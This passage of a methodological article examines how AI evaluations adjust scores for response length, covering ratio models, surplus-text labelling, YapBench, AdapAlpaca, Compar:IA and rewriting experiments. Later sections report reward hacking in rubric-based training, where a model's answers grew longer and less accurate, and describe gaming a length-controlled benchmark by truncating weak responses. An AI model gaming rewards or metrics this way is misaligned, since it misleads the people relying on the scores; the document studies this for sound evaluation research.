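The men averaged 102 ml per beat and 70.3 kg, or 1.45 ml per kilogram. At that rate a 90 kg man should pump 131 ml per beat, but the line predicts only 108. The ratio sets the norm about 20% too high for him, so a healthy heart appears weak. For small men, it sets the norm too low. Most of the volume doesn't depend on weight, just as most of the AI scores doesn't depend on length, so dividing penalises heavier men and longer responses.

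Kronmal (1993), in *Spurious Correlation and the Fallacy of the Ratio Standard Revisited*, complained that researchers had largely ignored these warnings. He extended them to regressions with several variables and recommended avoiding ratios there altogether. He warned, for example, that dividing only the outcome by a variable can distort the coefficients of the other variables. An evaluator does this by dividing scores by length and then estimating the difference between two models.

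### Adding length as a second term

Nutrition researchers often include total energy in the regression alongside the ratio. In Tomova and colleagues' simulation without a common cause, adding total energy removed most of the ratio model's error. An evaluator could similarly regress score per 1,000 characters on both the AI model and the response length.

Suppose two equally good models both follow A's line, $46 + 2L$. One gives responses of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 characters, and the other gives responses of 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000. In a regression without a term for length, the wordier model's average ratio is lower by 11.5 points per 1,000 characters. Adding length reduces the gap to about 1 point per 1,000 characters, but it should be zero. The error remains because the ratio falls along a curve as length increases, while the added term fits a straight line.

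Dividing every term of the covariate model by length shows what the regression would need:

$$\frac{Y}{L} = c_0 \frac{1}{L} + c_1 \frac{M}{L} + c_2 + \frac{\text{error}}{L}$$

The equation contains $1/L$ rather than $L$, and Tomova and colleagues raised the same objection to the ratio model for diets. The AI model's effect also appears as $M/L$, so a constant lead of 4 points becomes 4 points per 1,000 characters at a length of 1,000 characters and only 1 point per 1,000 at a length of 4,000. A single coefficient for the AI model can't describe both. An evaluator could include all the right terms and weight each response by the square of its length, but the estimates would be identical to the covariate model's.

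Allison and colleagues suggest another repair, subtracting the intercept from every score before dividing. In the worked example, the pooled line has an intercept of 45.5. Subtracting it leaves A with 4.5 points for 2,000 characters and B with 10.5 for 3,000, so B leads with 3.5 points per 1,000 characters to A's 2.25. Like the weighted regression, this requires fitting the kind of model that division was meant to avoid.

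### Negative scores and arbitrary zeros

Dividing negative scores by length favours longer responses, because a larger divisor brings a score closer to zero. The reward model FsfairX gave −3.0312 to the long, wrong answer about autumn leaves and −3.0468 to the short, correct one. If the answers had 400 and 200 characters, their rewards per 1,000 characters would be −7.6 and −15.2, turning the wrong answer's tiny lead into a large one. When some rewards are positive and others negative, division penalises length in responses with positive rewards and favours it in those with negative rewards.

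Adding a constant to make all the rewards positive doesn't solve the problem, because the ranking can depend on the constant chosen. If the worked example's scores were all 40 points lower, A would have 10 points for 2,000 characters and B would have 16 for 3,000. B would then score higher per 1,000 characters, with 5.3 points to A's 5.0, whereas with the original scores A is ahead, with 25.0 to B's 18.7. The raw gap would still be 6 points and the equal-length gap 4. The order changes once the reduction exceeds 38 points.

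Rewards from models trained with the Bradley–Terry formula have no natural zero, yet Roitman's guide recommends dividing them by length. Arena's ratings also lack a natural zero, because their zero depends on the 1,000 points Arena adds. Allison and colleagues strongly discourage ratios for psychological test scores, which have no fixed zero either, and note that adding a constant to the scores does not change a regression's conclusions.

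Rubric points and log-probabilities do have a fixed zero. A response that meets no criteria earns no points, and a response that the model is certain to produce has a log-probability of zero. Summed log-probabilities also come closer than rubric points to being proportional to length, as division requires, because every token adds a negative amount and an empty sequence has a sum of zero. They are not exactly proportional, because longer responses still tended to have higher average log-probabilities even with SimPO's division by length.

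## Separating needed text from surplus text

Regression, subtraction and division all treat length as a single number. But a response can be long because it covers more of what the question requires, or because it repeats itself and adds pleasantries. Suppose two answers to a medical question each have 2,000 characters. One names four possible causes, while the other names two, restates the question and ends with a summary. An adjustment based only on total length treats both answers the same way. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a paper on the side effects of correcting reward models, warns that suppressing length uniformly can remove informative content.

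The partition model splits length into needed text, which the reader requires for a correct and clear answer, and surplus text, which is everything else. The evaluator can then adjust for surplus text alone, but the two are hard to measure.

### YapBench

For YapBench, released in January 2026, Borisov and colleagues wrote minimal sufficient answers and counted any characters beyond them. Of the benchmark's 304 prompts, 60 are empty or too vague to answer (such as "42" or "help"), 126 ask for a single fact, and 118 ask for one line of code.

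YapBench takes each model's median surplus in each of three categories and averages the medians. Using medians keeps a few very long responses from dominating the result. The table shows six of the 76 models tested, including the first and last.

| Model | Vague prompts | Single facts | One line of code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97.0 |
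| Grok 4.1 Fast | 27 | 263 | 4 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 | 539.8 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427.0 |

The least wordy model dates from 2023, but surplus text rose only weakly with release date (a correlation of 0.21 among 57 models). Models with similar averages can add surplus text in response to different kinds of prompts. GPT-5 adds almost none when answering factual questions but a lot when responding to vague prompts, while Grok 4.1 Fast does the opposite.

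Borisov and colleagues set the minimal answers themselves. They shortened each one through internal review, and rewrote or removed prompts that repeatedly led to disagreement about what was sufficient. The remaining prompts are therefore those with the easiest minimal answers to agree on, and the method would be much harder to apply to a request for an essay or medical advice.

On these prompts, the exact choice of minimal answer has little effect on comparisons between models. The paper gives the freezing point of water as "0°C" in one example and "0" in another, a difference of two characters. If two responses to the same prompt are both longer than the minimal answer, the difference in their surplus equals the difference in their lengths, whatever the minimal answer is.

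This also means that YapBench doesn't fully separate needed text from surplus text. It assigns the same amount of needed text to every response to a prompt, so holding surplus equal on that prompt is the same as holding total length equal. The benchmark doesn't check correctness, so a short wrong answer can have no surplus. To tell whether a longer response has more content or more padding, an evaluator has to label the text in each response.

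### AdapAlpaca and matching on length

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split the judge's preference instead of the text. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the conference EMNLP in November 2025. It assumes that the quality $Q$ that a judge sees in a response depends on the sum of two parts:

$$Q \propto D + H$$

Desirability, $D$, is the probability that the judge accepts the response. It reflects qualities such as correctness and consistency, and by definition doesn't depend on length. Information mass, $H$, is the amount of information in the response. Hu and colleagues measure it with conditional entropy, which generally rises with length.

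They tested this by having GPT-4 Turbo write altered answers to AlpacaEval's instructions and then judge them against its ordinary answers. Toxic, biased and illogical answers with about the same entropy as the ordinary ones won less than half the time, as did ordinary answers made three times as long by repetition. The amount of information also mattered, with detailed answers winning 65.8% of comparisons and concise ones 16.0%.

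The pasted answers are good evidence that this judge doesn't reward length regardless of content. The evidence that desirability and information mass can be cleanly separated is weaker, because a request for detail can change an answer's correctness or relevance as well as its information mass. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, answers averaging 913 words had higher entropy than answers averaging 708 words, but a lower win rate (67.0% versus 71.2%). They suggest that excessive length reduces desirability, which would mean that desirability depends on length in practice.

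Information mass also isn't the same as needed text, because irrelevant facts can raise entropy. Hu and colleagues warn that merely extending a response can also inflate entropy.

Hu and colleagues' benchmark, AdapAlpaca, controls for length by matching. GPT-4 Turbo wrote reference answers in five 200-word ranges, from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words, and the judge compares each response with the reference answer in the same range. Hu and colleagues also collected votes from 25 people, who compared responses with both AlpacaEval's usual reference and the matched ones. The table gives win rates for GPT-4 Turbo under three prompts.

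| Prompt asks for | Human votes, usual reference | AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate | Human votes, matched reference | AI judge, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detail | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detail, relevance and logic | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

When the references were matched for length, the AI judge's result was within about one point of the human vote. Hu and colleagues contrast this with AlpacaEval's regression, whose result for concise answers was 24 points above a human vote on answers of different lengths. But a length-controlled result should differ from that vote if people also favour longer answers. The human vote on matched answers is a fairer standard, and the regression's result was only 5.6 points above it.

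Hu and colleagues repeated the tests with Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B. Across the nine combinations of model and prompt, the regression's average error was 13.6 points against the ordinary votes and 8.3 against the matched votes. Their criticism is best supported by the concise answers from Llama and Qwen, which the regression overrated by about 20 points against both sets of votes.

Matching doesn't require a formula for the effect of length, but AdapAlpaca matches lengths only roughly. Reference answers average 146 words in the lowest range and 355 in the next, so a response that grows from 199 to 201 words is compared with a reference answer more than twice as long. The paper also found that direct preference optimisation raised the win rate of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and by 7.0 on AdapAlpaca, while its average response grew from 184 to 267 words.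 Many responses probably crossed the 200-word boundary, so AdapAlpaca may understate the improvement at equal length.

Matched win rates also don't predict how two models would do against each other. The references of 600–800 words beat AlpacaEval's usual reference 71.2% of the time, and those of up to 200 words beat it 20.7% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the longer references would beat the shorter ones about 90% of the time. Two models could therefore each win half their matched comparisons even though the judge would usually prefer the wordier model's responses to the other's.

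Matching and regression can still lead to the same conclusion. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) used both to check whether length explained how reward models scored stereotypical sentences compared with unrelated ones. Adjusting to equal length by regression changed the scores by at most 0.11, and comparing stereotypical sentences with unrelated ones of matched length did not reverse any model's preference.

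Like the covariate model, AdapAlpaca estimates a gap at equal total length. Like a partition model, it allows for the fact that longer text can carry more information, but it doesn't measure how much of a response is needed, so it compares a 500-word response full of content and one that is half padding with the same reference.

### What to hold equal

In the worked example, 1,000 characters add 5 points if needed and subtract 1 if surplus. B leads by 6.5 points when surplus text is held equal and by 4 when total length is held equal. The second lead is smaller because, at a fixed length, B can have more needed text only if it has less surplus.

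The two results differ in other ways if B's extra 1,000 characters have a different composition. The table varies only that composition.

| Held equal | Extra text half needed, half surplus | Extra text all needed | Extra text all surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Surplus text | 6.5 | 9 | 4 |
| Needed text | 3.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Total length | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Both kinds of text | 4 | 4 | 4 |

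The row for surplus text shows how far B would lead if it padded no more than A but could still say more. This suits an evaluator who wants to give credit for thoroughness. The row for total length compares responses of equal length, which is more useful if every response has the same limit. When all of B's extra text is surplus, holding total length equal leaves B only 1 point ahead, because using the length slope of 2 amounts to counting half of the padding as needed text. The last row isolates B's other qualities, such as accuracy.

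### A coefficient for each kind of text

An evaluator could try to hold surplus text equal by regressing scores on model identity and surplus alone. This gives the correct 6.5 in the example only because needed and surplus text vary independently within each model. In real responses, they may rise together. If their correlation within each model were 0.5, the regression would estimate that surplus *raises* scores by 1.5 points per 1,000 characters, and would put B's lead at 5.25.

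The partition model for diets has the same weakness, and the all-components model avoided it in the simulations by Tomova and colleagues. The counterpart for text gives each kind its own coefficient:

$$Y = f_0 + f_1 M + f_2 N + f_3 S$$

In the example, this regression recovers 4, 5 and −1 for $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, whether or not the two kinds of text are correlated. B's lead at equal surplus is therefore $4 + 5 \times 0.5 = 6.5$. The evaluator can also find the effect of replacing one kind of text with the other by subtracting coefficients, as Tomova and colleagues do for foods. Replacing 1,000 characters of surplus text with needed text adds $5 - (-1) = 6$ points.

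The model can include more than two kinds of text. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (Poddar, Koley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes six: the minimal answer, additional helpful information, explanations, conversational remarks, redundant text and irrelevant text. If each kind has its own coefficient, nobody has to decide beforehand whether an explanation is needed. If explanations raise the score, their coefficient will be positive.

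An evaluator who includes a term for every kind of text should not add one for total length, because the data can't determine how much credit belongs to length itself. Most software would drop a term or report an error. A regression that penalises large coefficients would still produce numbers, but the penalty would determine how it divided the credit.

The closest published example is *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025). Professional copy editors marked passages with problems such as irrelevance, low information density and repetition, and judged whether each text as a whole was "slop", meaning low-quality writing of the kind associated with AI. In a regression with a coefficient for each kind of problem, irrelevance was the strongest predictor of that judgement overall. In news articles, low density and irrelevance were significant predictors. In short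 answers to search queries, factual errors and poor structure mattered most. The regression used marked passages rather than the length of every kind of text, so it isn't a full all-components model, but its results suggest fitting separate coefficients for different tasks.

### How reliable the labels are

Poddar and colleagues labelled the text of 500 responses from ten models to mostly factual questions. On average, the minimal answer made up about 42% of the text, additional information 21% and irrelevant text 18%. Two of the researchers labelled the same 50 responses, and their agreement had an F-measure of 0.764, where 1 would mean identical labels. They disagreed most about redundant text, particularly where it was mixed with the minimal answer and additional information.

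Agreement can be much higher on a simpler question. In *When LLMs Over-Answer*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 engineers to assess human and AI answers to 363 questions about the languages used to design computer chips. The AI answers came from four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1. The engineers found unnecessary material in 69.1% of the AI answers and 5.8% of the human ones. A second annotator rechecked some of the judgements and agreed 91.5% of the time. However, these were mainly yes-or-no verdicts on whole answers, and the engineers could see which answers came from AI.

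Labelling passages is harder, as the copy editors' results show. Between 64% and 80% of the passages one editor marked overlapped with passages another had marked, but the three editors agreed less about what was wrong. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.55 for low density, 0.24 for irrelevance and 0.15 for structural problems such as repetition.

Automatic labelling would make the partition model affordable for large benchmarks, but the results so far are mixed. Shaib and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same instructions as the editors. The editors had marked only 14% of the characters that GPT-5 marked, and GPT-5 missed 89% of the characters that the editors marked. For a much smaller Qwen model trained for the task, the figures were 32% and 70%.

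Ghafari, Kol and colleagues (2025), in *ConCISE*, had more success with a measure of the whole response. A language model summarises the response in two ways and produces a third version by deleting every word it can without changing the meaning. The measure is the average of how much shorter these three versions are than the original. Its correlation with human ratings of conciseness was between 0.47 and 0.63, depending on the model, whereas asking a model directly for a conciseness score gave a correlation of −0.11. The test may have been easy, because GPT-4o had been used to pad some of the answers. Ghafari and colleagues also point out that what counts as non-essential depends on the field. For example, a regulatory disclosure in a financial answer can look redundant but still be necessary.

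Labeling what a passage does may be easier than judging whether it is needed. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label phrases in 3,962 replies to people seeking emotional support, with categories such as advice, validation and paraphrasing. At least 95% of each AI model's replies paraphrased what the person had written. Restating a question is surplus in a factual answer, but in a supportive reply it can show that the writer has understood. The label "paraphrase" can apply to both, and the regression can then estimate the value of paraphrasing in each setting.

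Random labelling errors pull the estimated coefficients for needed and surplus text towards the overall length slope, which is 2 in the worked example. If random error made up half the variation in measured needed text among responses of the same length by the same model, the coefficients would move halfway to that slope, from 5 and −1 to 3.5 and 0.5. B's lead at equal surplus would fall from 6.5 to 5.75. With completely random labels, both coefficients would be 2, and the evaluator would learn no more than from a regression on total length.

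Labelling errors that affect one model more than the other are worse, because they can distort even the gap between the models when both kinds of text are held equal. If a labeller mistook 200 characters of needed text for surplus in each of B's responses, that gap would rise from 4 to 5.2. Collecting more responses wouldn't correct this, so an evaluator should check the labels separately for each model, ideally with labellers who don't know which model wrote the text.

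## Whether length is a bias or part of a good answer

Most public leaderboards record the total length of each response but don't label which text is needed and which is surplus, so whether to adjust for length depends on why longer answers score higher. If length raises the score regardless of content, adjusting for it removes an error. If better answers need more words, adjusting discards some of the quality the score was supposed to measure. Both can be true of the same scorer, and either could produce the same correlation between length and score.

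### How holding length fixed can mislead

A model can affect the score through the length of its answers, if the scorer rewards length, and through their content, if they cover more of what the question requires. Length is a mediator, so the raw score gap between models needs no correction for it. The gap at equal length is harder to estimate because covering more of the question makes an answer longer and can also raise its score, so content is a hidden common cause of length and score.

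*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), a test of how well language models reason about causes, calls this problem mediator–outcome confounding and notes that it biases estimates of direct effects. Using identical prompts or pairing models at random doesn't remove it, because two answers to the same prompt can still differ in content.

In a hypothetical example, a judge ignores length and awards 10 points for each relevant fact. Each fact takes 500 characters, and model B adds 1,000 characters of padding to every answer. Half of each model's answers contain two facts and half contain four.

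| Answer | Facts | Length in characters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, thin | 2 | 1,000 | 20 |
| A, thorough | 4 | 2,000 | 40 |
| B, thin | 2 | 2,000 | 20 |
| B, thorough | 4 | 3,000 | 40 |

Models A and B both average 30 points, and cutting B's padding would not change its score. B's answers average 1,000 characters more than A's, and among answers by the same model, an extra 1,000 characters comes with 20 more points. A regression with length as a covariate therefore puts B 20 points behind A. At 2,000 characters, it compares A's thorough answers with B's thin ones. Length is a collider here because facts and padding both add to it, so at a fixed length the model that pads more has room for fewer facts.

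Now suppose B's answers are longer because each includes one more fact than A's, not because of padding. B's raw lead is 10 points, and its answers are 500 characters longer. The length slope is still 20 points per 1,000 characters, so the regression subtracts 10 points. This removes B's credit for the extra facts that made its answers better, and the models come out equal.

Length and score are strongly linked in real data, even after researchers hold the prompt and the model fixed. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of how people rate AI responses, found that ratings rose by 5.56 points for each standard deviation increase in length, compared with 3.69 for a measure of relevance to the prompt. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that when an answer in a medical conversation was twice as long, its rubric score was 0.68 to 1.23 points higher, depending on the number of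 turns. Neither result shows whether length itself raised the scores, because the longer answers could also have contained more content.

A hidden common cause can also make length look harmful. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that each additional 100 words from an AI tutor was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding in the next turn. Long explanations may be harder for students to follow. But students who are more confused to begin with may also get longer explanations, and the paper lists this as a possible explanation for part of the pattern.

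### Why the votes on Compar:IA can't decide

Compar:IA is a French counterpart to Chatbot Arena, run by the country's culture ministry and digital agency. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 of its French-language votes that picked a winner. They reconstructed the text each voter could see, leaving out hidden reasoning. Their regression resembles Arena's style control, but its fullest version also includes readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary.

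In that version, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had 8.3% higher odds of winning. The increase was 44.6% among answers below the median length and 6.3% among those above it. This could mean that extra text helps most when an answer is missing something, or that voters simply like length up to a point.

The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Zilinskas and colleagues then used the version that adjusts for formatting to run three checks on whether the adjustment had removed a bias or a sign of quality.

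Models that used more bold text, lists and headers on average tended to have higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.60 for unadjusted ratings and 0.46 for adjusted ones. Good models may organise their answers better, or voters may be rewarding the formatting itself. Both sets of ratings come from the same votes, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

They then divided the models into three tiers by rating. One standard deviation more bold text was associated with 20.3% higher odds of winning in the bottom tier, 12.2% in the middle and 13.5% at the top. Presentation might matter more to voters when the answers are weak, but the votes also determined each model's tier.

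Finally, they compared each model's average formatting with the change in its rating after the adjustment, and found a correlation of −0.98. This follows almost automatically from the method, because the adjustment takes points away from a model roughly in proportion to how much it formats. The correlation therefore does not show that heavy formatters had been overrated. It would be close to −1 whether bold text misled voters or voters were right to value a clear layout. An adjustment for length alone would produce the same pattern between average length and the change in rating.

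Comparisons with other benchmarks didn't resolve the question. Across 38 models, the unadjusted ranking correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.70, and the full adjustment lowered it to 0.64, though the confidence intervals for both changes included zero. The full adjustment also lowered the correlation with five of six narrower benchmarks.

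Even a clear fall wouldn't prove that formatting makes answers better. If stronger models format more, formatting is a clue to a model's strength, and removing it loses that clue whether or not formatting helps readers. On the live leaderboard in July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that people who find the new order more plausible, as many would, are relying on prior expectations. They conclude that only an experiment that varies presentation and keeps content fixed could separate the two explanations.

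### Ratings that still follow length after adjustment

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten frontier models act as research agents, each training the same base model into an assistant. Visitors then compared the assistants' answers without knowing which assistant wrote each one. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

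Across the ten assistants, median answer length had a rank correlation of 0.78 with ratings before style control and 0.72 after it, a negligible difference for so few assistants. Style control reduced the gap between the best and worst assistants from 365 rating points to 208 but left the order of the ten much the same. Rank correlation depends only on order, so it doesn't reflect the narrower gap.

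The agents that built the best assistants may also have taught them to write more. If so, a correlation with length should remain after adjustment. Or the regression may have removed too little of the effect of length. Its length coefficient was estimated from 795 votes, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.37.

In a second stage, each agent received the votes on its own assistant and three more days to train it. The assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had been the lowest rated, with a median answer of 61 tokens. After the second stage, its median answer was 508 tokens, and its style-adjusted rating had risen from 207 points below a reference assistant from NVIDIA to 35 points below. An adjustment that fully removed the effect of length would give no credit for extra words alone, so either the longer answers contained more of value or the adjustment was incomplete. Because the earlier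 answers were so short, more valuable content probably explains at least part of the rise. However, long answers weren't necessary for a good rating. The median answer from the assistant trained by GPT-6 Astra fell from 519 tokens to 305, and its rating stayed level with the reference assistant's.

### Answers that become more complete and less accurate

Extra text can also raise quality in one respect and lower it in another. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Qwen model on medical questions. The reward was the weighted share of rubric items that a second model judged the answer to meet. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training.

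Rubric items that require an answer to include something, such as a particular fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Items that require it to avoid something, such as errors or invented claims, carried 8.6%. Three stronger models from different companies also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Presence items met | 27.6% | 42.5% |
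| Absence items met | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Among answers to the same question at different stages of training, longer answers met more presence items (a correlation of 0.53), while the correlation between length and absence items met was about zero. Longer answers made more claims of every kind, so answers that met more presence items also contained more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the proportion of claims that were false was no higher.

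Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question because pooling all the questions was misleading. Answers to hard questions met fewer rubric items and contained more errors, which hid the tendency for answers that met more items to also contain more errors.

When the three judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. This reversal is partly due to the instructions, since the prompt without the rubric asked for a conciseness rating and told the judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Whether the extra 3,700 characters are an improvement therefore depends on how much completeness is worth compared with accuracy and the reader's time, which no length adjustment can determine. The study also doesn't show that the rubric's emphasis on presence made the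 answers longer, because it didn't train a comparison model on a rebalanced rubric.

### Experiments that rewrite the answer

An experimenter can avoid the hidden common cause by changing an answer's length without changing its content. Asking a model to be brief changes both. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) asked models for concise replies, and an AI judge found the concise reply more expert than an ordinary one only 25.6% of the time and more helpful only 23.2% of the time. Slopes estimated from verbosity prompts therefore include the effect of changes in content. AdapAlpaca's matching on length doesn't control for content either.

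Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, asked GPT-4o to rewrite existing responses so that only one attribute changed, but rewriting tends to change other things too. In one test, a film review full of typos began with a vowel, and FsfairX gave it a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. Comparing the rewards before and after would attribute the whole two-point increase to the change in the first letter.

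RATE therefore rewrites the response a second time to restore the original attribute and compares the two rewrites. The review with its vowel restored also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect of the vowel was zero. For a long response $y$ and a reward model $R$, the effect of length is

$$\delta = R(y \text{ shortened, then lengthened}) - R(y \text{ shortened})$$

GPT-4o has rewritten both versions, so corrections it makes every time cancel out. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that these side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward adds to that of the attribute.

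For several leading reward models, RATE's estimate of the effect of length was much smaller than the plain difference in reward between long and short responses. Reber and colleagues suggest that the length bias of reward models may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. The assumption about direction is doubtful for length, because a model asked to lengthen a text may add an example, while one asked to shorten it may remove one. RATE's estimate of the effect of length would then include the value of the example. But useful additions would make the estimate too large, so they can't explain why it was small.

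*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the same double rewriting and also collected human judgements. The researchers created a shorter and a longer answer to each of 100 questions from Chatbot Arena and took the majority view of three people on each pair. Reward models and AI judges preferred the longer answer 60.1% of the time. Of the five features tested, AI judges differed most from people on length and vagueness.

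This doesn't necessarily contradict RATE's result, because a scorer can often give the longer version a higher score, but only slightly higher. The rewrites also changed more than length. One example turns a 10-word sentence about the benefits of exercise into 41 words that mention jogging, cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol. A person might reasonably like those details or find them a nuisance.

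The cleanest test on people used peer reviews rather than AI answers. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) took ten reviews of submissions to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and padded them by hand, repeating summaries and copying in the papers' abstracts. This raised their average length from 268 to 755 words without adding new content. The researchers randomly assigned 458 experienced reviewers to read either the original or the padded version of one review. The padded versions scored 4.29 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.73 for the originals. Scores for coverage rose more than those for any other criterion, even though the padded reviews covered nothing more.

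People can therefore reward padding, at least when they see only one version of an answer. Voters who see two answers side by side might notice it more easily. In AdapAlpaca's tests, an AI judge making such comparisons usually rejected answers that merely repeated themselves.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write excellent, good and intermediate answers to 30 legal tasks and asked practising lawyers to compare them. The better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so it was hard to tell from the votes alone whether the lawyers were responding to quality or length. The researchers then regenerated the weaker answer to make it longer than the excellent one and asked the same lawyers to judge again. Their preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

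To interpret the drop, Yang and colleagues assumed that reversing the lengths reversed the effect of length and changed nothing else. With $Q$ for the advantage due to quality and $L$ for the advantage due to length, the two win rates are

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Solving these gives 13.3 percentage points for length and 7.0 for everything else, so about two-thirds of the original advantage was associated with length. The 95% interval for the remaining share runs from 5.8% to 56.5%. The assumption is also strong. Adding several hundred words to a weaker answer may add useful analysis, and the researchers say their calculation can't separate length bias from such improvements.

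### What would settle the question for one task

The missing experiment would vary padding and content separately, as the tutoring study recommends. An editor could take answers from the models being compared and write two longer versions of each. One would add only repetition and filler, and the other would add the same number of characters of relevant new material. The same kind of raters that produce the benchmark's scores would then judge randomly assigned versions in the benchmark's usual format.

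If padding raises the score, the scorer is rewarding text that doesn't help the reader, which is bias. If padding has no effect but new material raises the score, longer answers score higher because of their content, and removing that advantage would discard quality. If both raise the score, the size of the padding effect matters. Suppose answers gain 2 points per 1,000 characters in ordinary data but only 0.5 points from 1,000 characters of padding. If model B's extra 1,000 characters are all padding, the evaluator should subtract 0.5 points from its lead rather than 2.

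The scores can't show whether raters give new material more credit than it deserves. Testing this requires an independently measured outcome, such as whether a student solves the next problem or a doctor reaches the right diagnosis. If the fuller answers score higher but people do no better with them, the extra credit is also a bias for that task, even though the added material was accurate and relevant.

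Such an experiment needs about 200 independent side-by-side votes to detect that raters choose the padded version 60% of the time instead of 50%, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Detecting a rate of 55% takes about 800 votes. The answers should also be about as long as those the benchmark normally compares, because on Compar:IA length mattered much more among short answers than among long ones.

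## What happens when an adjusted score becomes a target

An adjustment that compares finished models fairly can still fail once developers respond to it. The length slope describes how score and length were related before anyone had a reason to change that relationship. A developer who knows the formula can produce responses for which the relationship no longer holds. Nutrition research has no close parallel to this problem, because people don't choose their meals to take advantage of the adjustment.

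### Cutting weak answers short on AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues attacked their own benchmark by cutting all but the strongest GPT-4 responses to a few characters. The table shows the resulting win rate under each scoring method. The length-normalised and length-balanced figures are the raw win rate of 3.7% plus the published gains.

| Scoring method | Win rate after truncation | Gain over the raw win rate |
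|---|---|---|
| Raw | 3.7% | 0 |
| Length-normalised | 7.3% | 3.6 |
| Regression with a penalty on the length coefficient | 12.2% | 8.5 |
| Regression without the penalty | 25.9% | 22.2 |
| Length-balanced | 44.5% | 40.8 |

Suppose a developer attacks the regression by leaving 10% of the responses intact and truncating the rest to a few characters. The intact responses win 60% of the time and the truncated ones win 1% of the time, so the raw win rate is 6.9%. Since almost every very short response loses, the regression can attribute the losses entirely to length, with a length coefficient of about 5. Setting the length term to zero then gives an adjusted win rate of 60%, as if the truncated responses would have done as well as the intact ones.

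A penalty on large coefficients makes the regression attribute more of the losses to the model. If the penalty kept the coefficient at 2, the adjusted win rate in this example would be 27%.

The length-balanced win rate did worst because half of its weight goes to prompts on which the model wrote the longer response, and few such prompts remained after truncation. The published figures imply that the model won at least 85% of those few, which accounts for nearly all of the 44.5%.

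The attack would not have helped GPT-4 under either version of the regression. With their responses intact, the GPT-4 versions listed in the paper had adjusted win rates of at least 30.2%. But a developer could truncate only the responses that the judge would almost certainly reject. This would lose few raw wins and could still raise the adjusted win rate. The developer can find those responses in advance by using the same judge to compare the model's responses with the same baseline's.

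### A medical system tuned to a length penalty

Developers can also respond to an adjustment without trickery. *MDIA* describes a medical system of the same name in which several AI agents work on each question. Its developers tested it in May 2026 on HealthBench Professional, which deducts points for length beyond 2,000 characters.

In their data, responses of 4,000–5,000 characters had a slightly higher average rubric score than those of 2,000–3,000. If these scores don't yet include the length penalty, applying it reverses their order. With the penalty calculated at the midpoint of each range, the longer responses score 0.64 and the shorter ones 0.67.

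The developers then capped the main text at 3,000 characters and told the agents to cut wordiness but keep doses, thresholds, warning signs and possible diagnoses. The middle two rows of the table are calculated from the mean lengths and the penalty formula.

| Measure | Before the cap | After the cap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in characters | 4,383 | 2,789 | −1,594 |
| Implied length penalty | 0.070 | 0.023 | −0.047 |
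| Implied score before the penalty, GPT-5.4 as grader | 0.687 | 0.650 | −0.036 |
| Published score, GPT-5.4 as grader | 0.617 | 0.627 | +0.011 |
| Published score, Gemini 2.5 Pro as grader | 0.677 | 0.659 | −0.019 |

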